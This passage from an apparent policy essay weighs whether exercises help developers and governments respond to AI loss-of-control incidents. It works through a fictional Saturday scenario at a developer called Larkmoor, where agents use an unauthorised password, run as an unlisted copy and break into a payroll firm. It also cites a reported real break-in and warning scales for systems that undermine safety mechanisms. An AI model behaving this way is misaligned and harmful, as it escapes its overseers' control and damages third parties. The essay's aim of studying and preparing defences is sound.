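To see how these differences combine, suppose a fictional developer, Larkmoor, receives an ambiguous alert early on a Saturday. The table shows which kind of preparation would help most at each step. "Moderate" evidence means that similar preparation seems to have helped in other kinds of real emergency. "Weak" evidence comes only from exercises, simpler tasks or reasoning about what went wrong. None of the evidence is strong, because nobody has compared how prepared and unprepared organisations handle AI incidents.

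| Time | What happens | What would help most | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 2:10 am | An alert reports that an agent in a test has used a password that nobody gave it. The cause may be a fault in the test. | Familiarity with such alerts | Weak |
| 2:40 am | The engineer on call can't explain the alert, so she pauses the test without waiting for a manager. | A tested plan that lets her do this | Moderate |
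| 4 am | Similar activity continues from a second copy of the model, which is missing from the company's list. | A tested plan for stopping every copy | Weak |
| 5 am | Staff suspect that agents can read the company's messages, and switch to separate phones. | A tested plan | Moderate |
| 8 am | Logs suggest that agents have entered the systems of a payroll company, which is closed for the weekend. | Relationships | Moderate |
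| 11 am | Larkmoor calls the government's duty officer, who asks whether a foreign state could be responsible. | Relationships | Weak |
| 4 pm | Officials have to decide whether this is a national emergency. | A tested plan with an agreed threshold | Weak |
| Sunday, 2 am | Ministers decide whether to order cloud companies to disconnect thousands of servers, some of which hospitals use. | Perhaps familiarity with deciding on poor information | Very weak |

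Some of the best evidence for exercising applies to the engineer's decision at 2:40 am. In Manchester, ambulance controllers could send patients to hospitals without phoning them first, because a tested plan had already set how many each would take, while fire crews waited for a call from an overloaded inspector. The engineer is in a similar position to the controllers if the plan authorizes her to pause the test. She may still hesitate if she has never done so before and the test cost a million dollars, so a few practice pauses would be worthwhile.

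People miss problems like the second copy of the model when they only talk about a response. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the break-in, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had since found. In a tabletop exercise, Larkmoor's staff would say they were stopping every copy, and the facilitator would probably accept this. To find the missing one, they would have to try to stop everything for an hour and then check what was still running. That would interrupt real research, so managers might prefer the tabletop exercise.

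The call to the payroll company shows the limits of building relationships in advance. Responders who already knew each other communicated better in large wildfires, but Larkmoor can't know beforehand which of several million companies its agents will enter. It can get to know its cloud provider and a few likely targets. At any other company, it needs a security contact who answers at weekends, and Anthropic's trouble reaching the third organisation suggests that it won't always find one.

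The government's response depends on the answer to the duty officer's question, as it did in Robot Insurgency. If the officer has worked with Larkmoor's security team, she may trust its account sooner. That saves time if the account is right, but she also needs somebody who can check it. Shamir and colleagues' participants wanted governments to have their own technical experts for this reason. An exercise can reveal that a government lacks these experts, but it can't make up for their absence.

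By Sunday morning, practice helps much less. The ministers need to know how likely it is that agents are still running, whether disconnecting the servers would stop them, and how many patients would be harmed. They would probably discuss the decision more calmly if they had made a similar one in an exercise. But nobody knows whether they would choose better, and an exercise could make them overconfident if its designer had decided in advance that disconnecting the servers would work.

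### Exercise now, or wait for better knowledge?

RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that a loss of control is increasingly plausible and that there are no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. They recommend that developers set out how staff should escalate a warning, and hold regular training exercises to make sure that this works. A year after they published this, staff failed to pass on early warnings effectively in the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in supports their view that escalation needs attention, but it doesn't yet show that exercises would improve it, because there is no comparable developer that had held them regularly.

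Smith and colleagues also expect policy on advanced AI to develop mainly through crises rather than through laws passed in advance. They think contingency plans can improve the response even if nobody can predict the details. COVID-19 offers some support for this, because influenza exercises had exposed shortages that mattered for a different virus, although exposing a shortage helps little if nobody fixes it.

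Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) want decision-makers to agree before a crisis on how they will respond. They held two tabletop exercises and concluded that policymakers understood much less than AI researchers about what a loss of control could involve. Their report, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes six warning levels. At Level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes measurable harm, or systems that operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms. At Level 5, attempts to regain control have failed and the harm is large-scale.

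The July break-in shows why officials should try out such a scale before relying on it. The agents were taking part in an internal test, which points to Level 1, but they broke into another company's working systems, which points to Level 4. Two sensible officials could therefore rate the incident three levels apart. A tabletop exercise could expose this in an afternoon, and the scale's writers could then revise the definitions.

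Sceptics can argue that a plan for something nobody understands may be worse than no plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes Peter Huang, who took part in an April 2025 exercise about ambiguous signs of a loss of control at an AI developer. He said that no plan existed for such events and that "it seems impossible to develop one" that could deal with them comprehensively. Huang was not arguing against exercises, and he valued the workshop as a starting point. Lee Clarke's argument about "fantasy documents" goes further. It implies that a government that had treated a rogue AI system as an ordinary cyberattack in every exercise could wrongly convince itself that it could control one.

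Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept some of the sceptics' premises. They expect that AI systems could cause a loss of control in unforeseen ways. A system may already be in wide use by the time the signs are serious, they expect, and it could act too quickly for people to contain it. Somani and colleagues similarly warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of enough resources before anybody notices. If they are right, practising the response to a late and severe crisis may achieve very little and could take money and attention away from detection and prevention.

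These are good reasons to rehearse the early stages and to avoid treating a successful exercise as proof of safety, but weaker reasons not to exercise at all. Pausing a test, finding every copy of a model and calling a victim at the weekend are useful in many kinds of incident, and developers got some of these tasks wrong in 2026, when the harm was still limited. Practising them is also a small expense compared with the damage from a bad response. An elaborate scenario in which ministers defeat a rogue AI system is harder to justify as training, though it may still reveal what ministers would need.

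Hardly any of this preparation would address a gradual loss of control over AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that members of their working group expect a loss of control to happen this way, as AI systems gain influence over economic and social decisions, rather than through a sudden attack. Such a crisis would have no obvious first 24 hours. To rehearse for it, an organiser could give officials a year's worth of minor incident reports, one at a time, and see at which report they decide to act.
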